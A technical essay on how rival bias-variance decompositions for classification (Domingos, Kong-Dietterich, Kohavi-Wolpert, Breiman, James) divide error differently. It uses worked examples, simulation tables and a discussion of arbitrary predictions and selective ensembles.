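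Domingos defended the assumption by saying he was interested in how bias and variance change between settings, not in their absolute values. The defence holds for the direction of a change on any one case, but noise still affects its size. If the main prediction switches from the worse class to the optimal one on a case with noise of 0.2, the true bias falls by 1, but the measured bias falls by only 0.6 on average. Chen and colleagues say that noise terms cancel when one compares two models. This is true for squared loss, but under zero-one loss their theorem multiplies the noise by c₁, which differs between models, so the noise doesn't cancel exactly.

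### Borrowing labels from nearby cases

James estimates the noise by treating the labels of similar cases as repeated labels for the same case. For each case, he finds the three closest inputs in the dataset and takes their most common label as the optimal prediction. His noise estimate is the share of nearby labels that differ from that prediction.

The method assumes that the probability of each class changes gradually between neighbouring cases. Where it changes abruptly, neighbours on opposite sides of the boundary have different labels even if there is no noise, and the estimate is too high. Using only three labels makes the estimate too low, giving 0.21 when the true noise is 0.30. Using more neighbours reduces this underestimate but worsens the overestimate at abrupt boundaries, because the additional cases are less similar. An analyst can repeat the calculation with several neighbourhood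 sizes, and should distrust any conclusion about bias that changes with the size.

On a dataset of glass fragments, James estimated the noise at 17%. The nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 had an error rate of 29.9%, of which he attributed 9.2 percentage points to bias and 3.7 to variation. If he had assumed zero noise, he would have attributed about 26 points to bias. Even after this correction for noise, bias added more error than variation for all seven classifiers he tried.

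### A sum or a product

James uses the same definitions of bias and variance as Domingos but objects to presenting the formula as a sum. For two classes, the multipliers are themselves made of bias and variance:

c₁ = (1 − 2B)(1 − 2V) and c₂ = 1 − 2B

James concludes that the decomposition is really multiplicative. A little algebra makes this plainer:

1 − 2 × expected loss = (1 − 2N)(1 − 2B)(1 − 2V)

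In the first worked example, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.32, which again gives a loss of 0.34. The right-hand side is a product because, with two classes, two differences cancel. The label can differ from the optimal prediction, the optimal prediction from the main prediction, and the main prediction from the model's. The model is wrong if exactly one or all three of these differences occur, and right otherwise.

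So the amount that variance adds to the error depends on the noise. If 30% of the models differ from the majority prediction on an unbiased case, the variation adds 0.30 to the error when there is no noise, 0.24 when the noise is 0.1, and 0.06 when the noise is 0.4. Domingos's variance term is 0.30 each time, and the difference appears in the noise term. An analyst who wants to know how much error the variation causes should therefore report James's variance effect.

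Domingos accepts that his formula isn't always a plain sum. He argues that researchers learn more by using the same definitions of bias and variance for all losses, and working out how the error depends on them, than by designing definitions for each loss so that the terms add up. His main evidence is the variance term's change of sign on biased cases, which definitions designed to avoid it would have hidden. His definitions also link bias and variance to the voting margin, which other researchers had used to explain why ensembles work. Their margin is negative when the majority vote is wrong, so without noise, more variance lowers it on an unbiased case and raises it on a biased one.

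A single set of definitions is also useful for losses that the formula doesn't cover. Absolute loss, the distance between a prediction and the true value, has no decomposition of this form. But Domingos proves that for any loss that behaves like a distance, the expected loss is at most N + B + V. Zero-one loss also behaves like a distance, and in the first worked example the upper bound is 0.40, while the actual loss is 0.34.

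Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they lose the decomposition by defining variance without a main prediction. For example, if groups A and B from the previous section have no noise and the majority vote is right wherever it isn't tied, each group's error rate equals its average main-prediction variance, which is 10% for A and 12% for B. Average pairwise disagreement is 0.18 for A and 0.12 for B, so A's labels change more often on retraining even though A has fewer errors.

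## How rival decompositions judge the same classifiers

Domingos's formula is one of several that researchers proposed between 1995 and 2003 for splitting a classifier's error under zero-one loss. The others define bias and variance differently, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. In one simulation, a decision tree is the least variable of seven classifiers by one definition and the most variable by all the others.

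Three error rates are enough to state most of the definitions. For a single test case:

- e is the expected error of a randomly drawn model.
- eₘ is the error of the main prediction.
- N is the noise, as in Domingos's formula.

If the label is class i with probability qᵢ, and a share pᵢ of the models predict class i, then e = 1 − Σqᵢpᵢ.

*Arcing Classifiers* (Breiman, 1998) gives a two-class example in which the label is class 1 with probability 0.9 and 60% of the models predict class 1. A model is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so e is 0.42. The main prediction is optimal, so eₘ and N are both 0.10. If only 40% of the models predict class 1, the main prediction becomes class 2. Then e is 0.58 and eₘ is 0.90, while N is still 0.10. The first case is unbiased and the second is biased, and the definitions below divide up the error in each.

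### Five ways to divide the same error

Kong and Dietterich (1995), in *Error-Correcting Output Coding Corrects Bias and Variance*, published the first decomposition for zero-one loss. A case has a bias of 1 if a randomly drawn model is wrong more than half the time, and 0 otherwise. The variance is whatever remains:

variance = e − bias

The unbiased case has a bias of 0 and a variance of 0.42, and the biased case has a bias of 1 and a variance of −0.42. Bias and variance always add up to the error, but variance is negative in every biased case.

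Domingos defends this definition as sound but incomplete. With two classes and no noise, Kong and Dietterich's variance has the same magnitude as the main-prediction variance, and its sign is the multiplier c₂ from his formula. With noise, the definition has a more basic problem, because it can give a nonzero variance to a classifier whose prediction never changes. In the example, a Bayes-optimal classifier that always predicts class 1 has a variance of 0.10. With three classes whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the Bayes-optimal classifier is wrong 60% of the time, so it has a bias of 1 and a variance of −0.4.

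Kohavi and Wolpert combine the variance described earlier with their own measures of noise and bias:

noise = ½(1 − Σqᵢ²), bias = ½Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)², variance = ½(1 − Σpᵢ²)

Expanding the squares shows that the terms add up to e. The unbiased case gives 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.42, and the biased case gives 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.58. The variance is the same in both cases because it depends only on the votes.

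The bias term is harder to justify, because it is zero only if the vote shares equal the label probabilities. If 90% of the models in the example predict class 1, the bias is zero and the error is 0.18. If all of them predict class 1, the bias is 0.01 and the error is 0.10, the lowest possible. The best classifier therefore has more bias than a worse one. Domingos calls this a serious problem, and James makes the same criticism.

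Breiman assigns all the avoidable error on a case, e − N, to variance if the main prediction is optimal and to bias if it isn't. The other term is 0. The unbiased situation therefore has a variance of 0.32, and the biased one has a bias of 0.48. Bias, variance and noise add up to the error, neither bias nor variance can be negative, and the Bayes-optimal classifier has no bias. But in the biased situation the variance is 0 even though 40% of the models disagree with the majority.

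Breiman calls the terms "bias" and "variance" "somewhat misleading" for classifiers. He cares most that voting removes the variance, but voting can also raise the bias. In one of his simulations, he grew trees on 100 samples of 300 cases from a three-class problem and tested them on 18,000 further cases. The trees had a bias of 1.7 percentage points and a variance of 14.1. Their majority vote had no variance, but its bias was 2.9 points. On the biased cases, then, trees that disagreed with the majority had been lowering the error by 1.2 points, which Breiman's definition counts as a reduction in bias.

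Tibshirani's 1996 definition, as James describes it, measures the spread of the votes separately from its effect on error. The variance is the main-prediction variance, 1 − max pᵢ, which is 0.40 in both situations. Tibshirani splits the error into noise, a bias and an "aggregation effect", without including this variance as a term. The aggregation effect is the change in error from replacing the majority vote with a single model.

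James uses the same two parts for classifiers, calls them the systematic effect and the variance effect, and extends them to every symmetric loss function:

systematic effect = eₘ − N

variance effect = e − eₘ

The systematic effect and the variance effect add up to e − N by construction. The unbiased situation has a systematic effect of 0 and a variance effect of 0.32, and the biased one has 0.80 and −0.32. Breiman's simulated trees have a systematic effect of 2.9 points and a variance effect of 12.9.

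James leaves out losses that penalize false positives and false negatives differently, because he finds it unclear what bias and variance would mean for them. Domingos's formula covers such losses when there are two classes.

### Why the definitions part company

James traces the disagreement to squared loss, where three different calculations give the same variance:

1. The average loss of the predictions against the main prediction.
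2. The average loss of the predictions against the optimal prediction, minus the main prediction's loss against it.
3. The average loss of the predictions against the label, minus the main prediction's loss against it.

In the earlier case, with an average label of 0.7 and two equally likely models that score it 0.4 and 0.8, all three calculations give 0.04 under squared loss. The first gives it directly, the second as 0.05 − 0.01, and the third as 0.26 − 0.22. Under zero-one loss they disagree, giving 0.40, 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 and 0.58 − 0.90 = −0.32 in the biased case above. Anyone extending variance to classifiers has to pick one of the three, and squared-loss theory gives no basis for choosing. Tibshirani's variance follows the first, and Kong and Dietterich's is closer to the third.

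Only the first calculation measures spread alone, as James requires of a variance. The third gives the variance effect. James proposes reporting both, since an analyst may need either.

Bias divides in the same way. James's bias measures the distance between the main prediction and the optimal one, and the systematic effect measures how much that distance increases the expected loss. The two can differ widely. In one of his examples, under absolute loss, the label is 0 with probability 0.05, 1 with probability 0.50 and 2 with probability 0.45. The optimal prediction is the median, 1. A classifier that always predicts 2 has a bias of 1, but it raises the expected loss only from 0.5 to 0.6, a systematic effect of 0.1.

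His three-class example, which appeared briefly in the first section, makes the same point about variance. The label probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first learning process predicts the three classes with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the second with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Both have the second class as their main prediction, so eₘ is 0.6, N is 0.5 and the systematic effect is 0.1. Both also have a main-prediction variance of 0.5. Their errors are

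first process: 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.59

second process: 1 − (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.71

The variance effect is therefore −0.01 for the first process and +0.11 for the second. Predictions that differ from the most common one are mostly for the best class in the first process and the worst class in the second. The table shows the results of applying the other definitions to the same two processes.

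| Definition | Noise | Bias, first process | Variance, first process | Bias, second process | Variance, second process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Dietterich | none | 1 | −0.41 | 1 | −0.29 |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Breiman | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| James's effects | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Every row adds up to 0.59 for the first process and 0.71 for the second, so the second process's error rate is 12 percentage points higher. Under Kohavi and Wolpert's definition and Breiman's, the whole difference is bias, but under Kong and Dietterich's and James's, it is all variance.

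The example also shows why no definition can have every desirable property. The two processes have the same label probabilities, so the noise is the same. They have the same main prediction, so any bias that depends only on the main and optimal predictions is the same. Their votes differ only in which class gets which share, so any measure of spread is the same too. But their errors differ, so these three terms can't add up to the error for both processes.

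| Definition | Terms add up to the error | Variance is never negative | Best classifier has zero bias | Variance ignores the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Dietterich | Yes | No | Only with two classes | No |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Breiman | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tibshirani's and James's spread | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| James's effects | Yes | No | Yes | No |

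Zor and Windeatt (2021), in *A unifying approach on bias and variance analysis for classification*, go through a similar list of drawbacks and conclude that James's framework avoids them. That is a little generous, because they count negative variance against Kong and Dietterich, and James's variance effect can also be negative. His framework has the advantage of reporting the spread separately, so readers don't have to use a negative number to measure how much the predictions vary.

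### Seven classifiers and five variances

James compared the definitions on simulated data, where the noise and the optimal predictions are known. The data has 26 classes, each a round normal distribution in two dimensions with the same spread but a different centre. The classes overlap enough to make the noise 23.1%. James drew 100 fresh training sets, or 1,000 for the nearest-neighbour classifiers, each with 10 points per class, and recorded every model's predictions on a large set of test points. The training sets weren't bootstrap samples, so bootstrap error can't explain the results.

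Linear discriminant analysis assumes that each class is normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, which is true in this simulation. Bagging trains trees on bootstrap replicates and combines their predictions by vote. Error-correcting output coding also combines many trees, each trained to separate one group of classes from the rest. All figures in the table are percentage points, averaged over the test points.

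| Classifier | Kong–Dietterich variance | Breiman variance | Kohavi–Wolpert variance | Spread around main prediction | Variance effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 3.3 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 24.8 |
| 11 nearest neighbours | 2.4 | 3.4 | 11.0 | 16.3 | 3.5 | 26.5 |
| 5 nearest neighbours | 2.3 | 4.5 | 12.4 | 18.8 | 4.5 | 27.6 |
| Bagged trees | 2.0 | 5.5 | 13.1 | 19.3 | 5.1 | 29.7 |
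| Output coding | 1.9 | 5.9 | 13.8 | 20.6 | 5.8 | 29.3 |
| 1 nearest neighbour | 3.3 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 31.0 |
| Single tree | 1.3 | 8.8 | 16.8 | 25.1 | 8.2 | 33.5 |

The single tree's variance is 1.3, 8.8, 16.8 or 25.1 points, depending on the definition. Most of these numbers are on different scales, so the ranking matters more than the size of the gap. Breiman's variance, Kohavi and Wolpert's variance, the spread and the variance effect all rank the seven classifiers in the same order, with the tree last. Kong and Dietterich's variance ranks the tree first and, if the one-neighbour classifier is left out, ranks the other six in exactly the reverse order.

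The tree's variance of 1.3 is small because large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The variance is negative at the 32.2% of test points where a randomly drawn tree is wrong more than half the time, and positive at the rest. The small net figure therefore does not show whether the trees agree with each other. On an average test point, one tree in four disagrees with the main prediction.

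These definitions suggest conflicting ways to improve the tree. By Kong and Dietterich's definition, bias accounts for 32.2 of the 33.5 points of error, which suggests using a more flexible classifier. Even after subtracting the noise, bias is 9.1 points and variance only 1.3. By James's definition, the variance effect is 8.2 of the 10.4 points of avoidable error, and by Breiman's the variance is 8.8. Either figure suggests using a less flexible classifier, or voting.

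Voting over bagged trees lowers the error from 33.5% to 29.7%. If every tree made the main prediction, the error would be 25.3%, but bagging can't achieve that because it has only one training set to resample. Bagging reduces the variance effect by 3.1 points and the systematic effect by 0.7. Under Kong and Dietterich's definitions, the same improvement is a 4.5-point fall in bias and a 0.7-point rise in variance. Whether bagging appears to work mainly by reducing variance or by reducing bias therefore depends on the decomposition, even when the predictions are identical.

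Linear discriminant analysis provides a check on the bias terms. Its assumptions are correct here, so bias should add nothing to its error. The systematic effect and Breiman's bias are both 0.0. Kong and Dietterich's bias is 21.5 points, or −1.6 after subtracting the noise. Kohavi and Wolpert's bias is 2.5 points, the highest of the seven classifiers (the tree's is 1.8), because, as explained above, a classifier that steadily predicts the best class has vote shares that don't match the label probabilities.

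Kong and Dietterich's definition does better on the kind of problem they designed it for. Dietterich and Kong's *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* reports results on a noise-free problem with six classes, with each model tested on a grid of 22,801 points. A nearest-neighbour classifier made 2,074 errors on average, 377 from bias and 1,697 from variance. Decision trees made 2,834, with 1,788 from bias and 1,046 from variance. Requiring at least 25 training rows in every leaf made the trees much more rigid, which raised their bias to 4,281 and cut their variance to 195. Letting 200 bootstrap trees vote cut the variance from 1,046 to 581, raised the bias to 2,067, and lowered the average number of errors to 2,648.

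Those are the expected results, and they show voting reducing variance, as Breiman says it does. Much of the trouble in James's simulation therefore comes from applying the definition to noisy labels. But even without noise, the variance is a sum of positive and negative amounts that can offset each other, so the figure of 195 could describe rigid trees that hardly differ, or trees that differ a good deal on both kinds of case.

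Analysts often use their software's definition of variance without choosing it themselves. *BVDecompose*, a tool in the widely used machine-learning package Weka, uses Kohavi and Wolpert's method, with 50 training repetitions by default. The program that Domingos published uses his own method. The two programs would give different numbers for the same classifier, both labeled "variance".

### A negative variance that hides added error

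James's second simulation has 10 classes and five training points per class. Its eight classifiers include trees with 5, 8 and 13 end points. The tree with five end points can predict at most five of the ten classes, so it has to do badly. Its error is 57.1%, compared with noise of 20.5%. Which classes it omits depends on the sample.

Kong and Dietterich's variance for this tree is −16.1 points, which wrongly implies that the trees' instability lowers the error. A randomly drawn tree does 19.1 points worse than the main prediction (the majority vote), which has an error of 38.0%. The variance is negative because a randomly drawn tree is wrong more than half the time at 73.3% of the test points. Often the trees scatter over several classes at these points, while their most common choice is still the best one. This can't happen with two classes, because when most models choose the best class,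 a randomly drawn model is right at least half the time.

| End points | Kong–Dietterich bias | Kong–Dietterich variance | Systematic effect | Variance effect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.3 | −16.1 | 17.5 | 19.1 | 43.8 |
| 8 | 41.0 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 13.4 | 30.1 |
| 13 | 28.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 26.0 |

The 4.2 is the error of 33.0 minus the bias of 28.8. James's paper prints 11.7 instead, which can't be right because the two terms would then add up to 40.5 rather than 33.0.

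By Kong and Dietterich's definition, larger trees had less bias and more variance, which is the textbook trade-off. By the other measures, there was no trade-off because larger trees had less bias, less spread and a smaller variance effect. James suggests this is because splitting the data further can mean averaging over less variable points. A researcher who saw only Kong and Dietterich's measures would see the textbook trade-off and have no reason to suspect that the definition had produced it.

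### How well spread predicts harm in practice

James offers evidence that spread and effect usually rise and fall together. If they always did, the distinction between them would matter little. Across the seven classifiers of the first simulation, their correlation is 99%. Over six datasets, the median correlation is 81.1% between spread and effect, and 96.6% between bias and the systematic effect.

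The variance effect should correlate strongly with the spread. With two classes, Domingos's formula gives the variance effect on a case as (1 − 2N)(1 − 2B)V, where N is the noise, B the bias and V the spread. The noise is the same for every classifier, so if few cases are biased, the effect grows roughly in proportion to the spread. That condition roughly held in the first simulation, where the main prediction was almost always optimal or nearly so.

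Real data give weaker support. The six datasets are the two simulations and four public datasets, and James's published figures are enough to calculate the correlation for each.

| Dataset | Correlation between spread and variance effect |
|---|---|
| Simulation with 26 classes | 0.99 |
| Simulation with 10 classes | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer | 0.95 |
| Vowel sounds | 0.67 |
| Glass fragments | 0.56 |
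| Skin diseases | −0.17 |

The median correlation across the four real datasets is 0.62. None of the correlations is precise, because each is based on only seven or eight classifiers, several of them closely related. Still, the skin-disease data show how variation can affect error differently in two classifiers with the same spread. The trees with five and ten end points both have a spread of 5.4 points, but variation lowers the smaller tree's error by 0.5 points and raises the larger one's by 2.9. The smaller tree is biased on 11.1% of the cases and the larger one on 6.0%, so dissenting predictions have more mistakes to correct in the smaller tree.

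Variance effects were negative in only 3 of the 28 combinations of classifier and real dataset. The largest negative effect was just −1.1 points, for linear discriminant analysis on the vowel sounds, where its predictions had a spread of 21.0 points. On the same data, bagged trees had a spread of 51.6 points and a variance effect of 7.1, only slightly more than the 6.6 of an 11-neighbour classifier with half the spread.

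Spread gives a fair first guess at which classifier loses more accuracy to instability, provided most main predictions are right. The variance effect measures this loss directly and takes no extra work to compute.

### Corrections for a limited number of models

Kohavi and Wolpert's formulas give biased estimates when applied directly to the vote shares from a limited number of models, as they warned. For two classes, the bias term is (q − p)². With B models, random error in the estimated vote share adds p(1 − p)/B to the bias term on average and subtracts the same amount from the variance, so their sum stays correct. With ten models and p = 0.7, that amount is 0.021.

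The correction subtracts p̂(1 − p̂)/(B − 1) from the bias estimate and adds it to the variance estimate, where p̂ is the observed vote share. Domingos objects that this obscures what the estimates mean, because the corrected bias estimate can be negative. Suppose q and p are both 0.7, so the true bias is zero, and the ten models split 7 to 3. The uncorrected bias estimate is 0 and the corrected one is −0.023. Some other splits give positive values, and over many repetitions the corrected estimates average zero. Rounding the negative ones up to zero would make the average too high again.

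The objection is weaker than it seems because it applies only when the label probability q is strictly between 0 and 1. Domingos, like Kohavi and Wolpert, assumed zero noise on real data, so q was always 0 or 1. For two classes, the corrected bias is then the share of pairs of models in which both are wrong, which can't be negative.

James's own bias estimate has a similar flaw, which he doesn't correct. In the first simulation, he estimates a bias of 1.6 points for linear discriminant analysis, although the true bias should be close to zero. Where two classes are almost equally likely, a majority of 100 votes can easily pick the wrong class, and each such point counts as fully biased. James found 100 training sets too few for the nearest-neighbour classifiers and used 1,000. Even then, the estimated bias was 1.6 for one neighbour and 0.9 for eleven, though he thinks both true values are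 almost zero.

The systematic effect was 0.0 for all of them. If the two leading classes have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, choosing the less probable one adds 1 to that case's bias but only 0.01 to its error. An analyst therefore needs far fewer models to estimate the systematic effect reliably than to estimate the bias.

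## Where the main prediction misleads

In Domingos's formula, both bias and variance depend on the main prediction. Cooper and colleagues refuse to use the main prediction because a single vote can change it when the models are almost evenly split, and because it can be the class that most models voted against when false positives and false negatives have different costs. Cooper's doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), makes the same case.

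### One vote at an even split

Suppose a two-class case has no noise and 51 of 101 models predict its correct class. If one of those models switches to the wrong class, the expected error rises by only about 0.01, but the bias goes from 0 to 1 and the formula subtracts the variance instead of adding it.

| Correct votes | Bias | Variance | Multiplier c₂ | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.495 | 1 | 0.495 |
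| 50 | 1 | 0.495 | −1 | 0.505 |

The variance stays the same because the minority has 50 votes either way, but the bias and the sign in front of the variance change. Breiman's terms and James's two effects jump at the same point, since they also depend on whether the main prediction is right. Kohavi and Wolpert's terms and pairwise disagreement barely change.

These jumps can also distort averages. Suppose the retrained models split almost evenly on a quarter of a test set, which is roughly what Cooper and colleagues found for random forests on COMPAS. Those cases add about 12.5 percentage points to the error rate, whichever class wins each close vote. If all the narrow majorities are right, the formula counts the 12.5 points as variance. If only half are right, it counts them as bias, and the net variance from these cases is zero. An analyst could then conclude that instability adds no error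 on these cases, even though their predictions vary the most.

The analyst also has to estimate the main prediction from a limited number of votes. Let p be the share of all possible models that predict the more popular class. The table shows how often the majority in a sample of models differs from the majority among all possible models, and how often two single models disagree.

| p | Two models disagree | Wrong majority, 25 models | 101 models | 1,001 models | 10,001 models |
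|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 50% | 46% | 42% | 26% | 2% |
| 0.55 | 49.5% | 31% | 16% | 0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 15% | 2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 2% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |

At p = 0.55, two separate runs of 101 models would produce different majorities about 26% of the time. A run of 101 models is plenty for most cases, but even 1,001 may be too few for those with p closest to 0.5.

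### Reliable and still arbitrary

Training more models helps the analyst identify the more popular class, but it does not reduce disagreement between the models. With 10,000 models and p = 0.55, the analyst can be practically certain which class is more popular, yet two models drawn at random still disagree 49.5% of the time.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, address the estimation problem by letting an ensemble abstain. They train n models, count the votes for a case and compare the two leading classes with a two-sided binomial test. The test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both classes were equally popular. If that probability is at most a chosen limit α, usually 0.05, the ensemble predicts the leading class. Otherwise it abstains.

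For any case, the probability that the ensemble predicts a class other than the true main prediction is at most α. Black and colleagues show from this that if the ensembles abstain on at most a share β of cases, two of them give different outputs on at most 2(α + β) of cases, counting an abstention as different from a label. With α and β both at 0.05, that limit is 20%, which is a fairly weak guarantee.

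Selective ensembles did much better in experiments than the guarantee requires. Black and colleagues trained neural networks on seven datasets, changing either the random seed or a single training row. When they changed the seed, at least two of 24 single models disagreed on 57% of the test cases in a German credit dataset and on 4% to 10% in each of the other datasets. No two selective ensembles of ten models gave the same case different labels, but they abstained on 29% of the German credit cases and on 3% to 6% of the cases elsewhere. Ensembles of 20 models abstained on 17% of the German credit cases.

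Replacing one training row changes a model far less than drawing a new bootstrap replicate does, so abstention rates would probably be higher with bootstrap models. Ensembles of five models never contradicted each other, but only because they abstained on every case. They abstained because even a unanimous vote of five has a probability of 0.0625 if the classes are equally popular, which is above the limit.

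The majority that the test requires shrinks as the ensemble grows. The table uses two classes and α = 0.05.

| Models | Closest vote that passes | Winner's share | Pairwise disagreement at that vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 75% | 0.39 |
| 101 | 61 to 40 | 60% | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 5,099 to 4,901 | 51% | 0.50 |

Cooper and colleagues object that a main prediction can be reliable and still arbitrary, because measuring a slim majority more precisely doesn't make it any larger. With enough models, nearly every case can pass the test, including people like the second person in COMPAS, as long as the true split isn't exactly even. Cooper and colleagues would instead require a minimum level of agreement that doesn't fall as the number of models rises. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024), a study of how voting errors change with ensemble size, raises a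 similar doubt about whether a correct but narrow vote is adequate.

Both sides are right, but about different questions. If an organisation deploys the whole ensemble, it needs to know whether a second ensemble would make the same decision, which is what the binomial test tests. If it deploys one model, or has to justify a decision to the person affected, it matters more that 45% of equally legitimate models would have decided otherwise.

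The guarantee is also limited when the votes come from bootstrap models, because it covers only the distribution the models were drawn from, and that distribution is built on one dataset. In an earlier example, models trained on fresh samples split evenly on a case, but 84% of the bootstrap models from one unlucky dataset chose class 1. With 101 models, a vote of 84% easily passes the test, so the selective ensemble would report a majority that doesn't exist among models trained on fresh samples.

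Neither approach detects errors that the models share. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that ensembles that abstain when too few members agree reduced disagreement on every dataset tested. But on an X-ray dataset, some images were still consistently misclassified because the ensemble members had the same systematic biases.

### When the minority becomes the main prediction

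Under zero-one loss the main prediction is simply the majority vote. This changes if a false positive costs C01 and a false negative costs a different amount, C10. To find the main prediction, Domingos treats each model's prediction as if it were the true label and looks for the class with the smallest average loss. If a share p of the models predict class 1, the two candidates have these losses:

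loss of choosing class 0 = p × C10

loss of choosing class 1 = (1 − p) × C01

Class 1 is therefore the main prediction whenever

p > C01 / (C01 + C10)

Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1 and a false negative a loss of 3, and 70 of 101 models predict class 0 while 31 predict class 1. The average loss is 31 × 3/101 = 0.92 for choosing class 0 and 70 × 1/101 = 0.69 for choosing class 1. The main prediction is therefore class 1, although more than two-thirds of the models predict class 0. For class 0 to be the main prediction, more than three times as many models would have to predict it as predict class 1, and here the ratio is only 2.3.

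Cooper and colleagues derived this result because Domingos doesn't discuss it. One summary line in their appendix swaps the two costs in the condition, but they are correct in the proof beside it.

Each model already applies the threshold, 1/4 in the example, to its own score, so applying it again to the vote share counts the costs twice. Suppose the 31 models that predict class 1 give the case a score of 0.30 and the other 70 give it 0.15. The average score is 0.20, so a classifier that averaged the scores and then applied the threshold would predict class 0. The main prediction is class 1 only because the rule treats the vote share, 0.31, as the probability of class 1, when it is the fraction of models whose scores crossed the threshold.

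### A variance that jumps ninefold

With unequal costs, it matters which prediction takes the place of the true label. To choose the main prediction, Domingos puts the models' predictions in that place. To calculate the variance, he puts the main prediction there instead. The 70 models that predict class 0 then count as false negatives, at a cost of 3 each, and the variance is

70 × 3/101 = 2.08

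This is three times the 0.69 that made class 1 the main prediction. With class 0 as the reference, the variance would have been 31 × 1/101 = 0.31. Class 1 was chosen because it is closest to the models' predictions, yet using it as the reference gives nearly seven times the variance that class 0 would give.

The reversal occurs because the variance has to equal the loss that fluctuation causes when the main prediction is right. If class 1 is the correct label, the 70 dissenting models make false negatives, and their average loss is 2.08.

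But combining it with a main prediction chosen the other way round makes the variance unstable. With 25 votes for class 1 out of 101, the main prediction is class 0 and the variance is 0.25. One more vote changes the main prediction to class 1 and raises the variance to 2.23, about nine times as much. Under zero-one loss, a near tie affects only the other terms, not the variance.

Heskes proves that if a loss with unequal costs splits cleanly into noise, bias and variance, the central prediction must be the one that minimizes the variance term. In the example, that would be class 0, with a variance of 0.31. Domingos never claimed a clean split for misclassification costs, so this doesn't refute his formula. But the result suggests that it is awkward to choose the central prediction with the loss's arguments in one order and then measure variance from it with the arguments in the other.

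### Domingos's theorem for unequal costs

Domingos proves, as his Theorem 4, that the formula c₁N + B + c₂V still gives the expected loss for two classes with unequal costs. Let a be the share of models that predict the optimal class. Let r be the cost of missing that class when it is correct, divided by the cost of predicting it when it is wrong. The multipliers are

c₁ = a − r(1 − a)

c₂ = 1 if the main prediction is optimal, and −r otherwise

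If the costs are equal, r is 1 and these become the multipliers for zero-one loss.

In the example, suppose the label is always 0. Then r = 1/3, and the bias is 1 because the main prediction is a false positive. The formula gives 1 − 2.08/3 = 0.31, which is correct because 31 of the 101 models make an error with a loss of 1.

The calculation is harder to follow when there is noise. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.6. Predicting class 1 then has an expected loss of 0.4 and predicting class 0 has an expected loss of 1.8, so class 1 is optimal and the noise is 0.4. Now r = 3, and c₁ = 0.31 − 3 × 0.69 = −1.77. The bias is zero, so the expected loss is −1.77 × 0.4 + 2.08 = 1.37. Calculating it directly as 0.31 × 0.4 + 0.69 × 1.8 gives the same result.

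Cooper and colleagues accept the theorem but call it "very carefully constructed" and too specific to be useful in practice. They also argue that a decomposition shouldn't be called unified if it needs different multipliers for each loss function. This second complaint is partly a matter of taste, since Domingos prefers fixed definitions. Domingos acknowledges that the theorem covers two classes, that the case of more classes remains open, and that a loss that is nonzero for correct predictions would need another term.

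The proof supports the first complaint more strongly than Cooper and colleagues suggest, because it never uses the fact that the main prediction has the smallest average loss. Either class can serve as the reference. If class 0 is the reference and the label is always 1, the bias is 3, the variance is 0.31 and c₂ is −3, which gives a loss of 3 − 0.92 = 2.08. The loss is the same with class 1 as the reference, where the bias is zero and the variance is 2.08. Either class also works as the reference in the two-class theorem under zero-one loss. Choosing the main prediction as the reference therefore needs some justification other than the fact that the terms add up.

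### What the pairwise measures give up

Comparing the models with each other avoids these problems because it doesn't need a vote to pick a winner. The table shows how halving both costs affects the measures for the same 70-to-31 vote. The decision threshold stays at 1/4, so no model changes any prediction.

| Measure | Costs 1 and 3 | Costs 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Domingos's variance | 2.08 | 1.04 |
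| Average cost between two models | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Share of models outvoted by the majority | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Self-consistency | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Domingos's variance depends on the scale of the costs in the same way as the pairwise cost. The pairwise cost also ignores which error has the higher cost, because it depends only on the sum of the two costs. Costs of 2 and 2, for example, would give 0.86 for the same votes. For a fixed pair of costs, the pairwise cost is a multiple of pairwise disagreement, so it adds no information.

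Self-consistency avoids both problems, but it can depend heavily on the decision threshold. Suppose the models' scores for a person are normally distributed around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, 2% of the models predict class 1 and self-consistency is 0.96. With a threshold of 0.25, 69% predict class 1 and self-consistency falls to 0.57. A self-consistency figure therefore describes a learning process at a particular threshold, and figures from studies with different thresholds aren't comparable.

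Cooper and colleagues think losing Domingos's decomposition matters little, because they want to measure arbitrariness and don't need its noise or bias terms for that. They add that earlier fairness studies that adopted Domingos's definitions didn't use the decomposition in practice either.

Pairwise disagreement isn't cut off from error entirely. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) describes a split, due to Lacasse and colleagues, that needs no main prediction. Draw two models at random. With two classes, if they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so

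average error = ½ × pairwise disagreement + joint error

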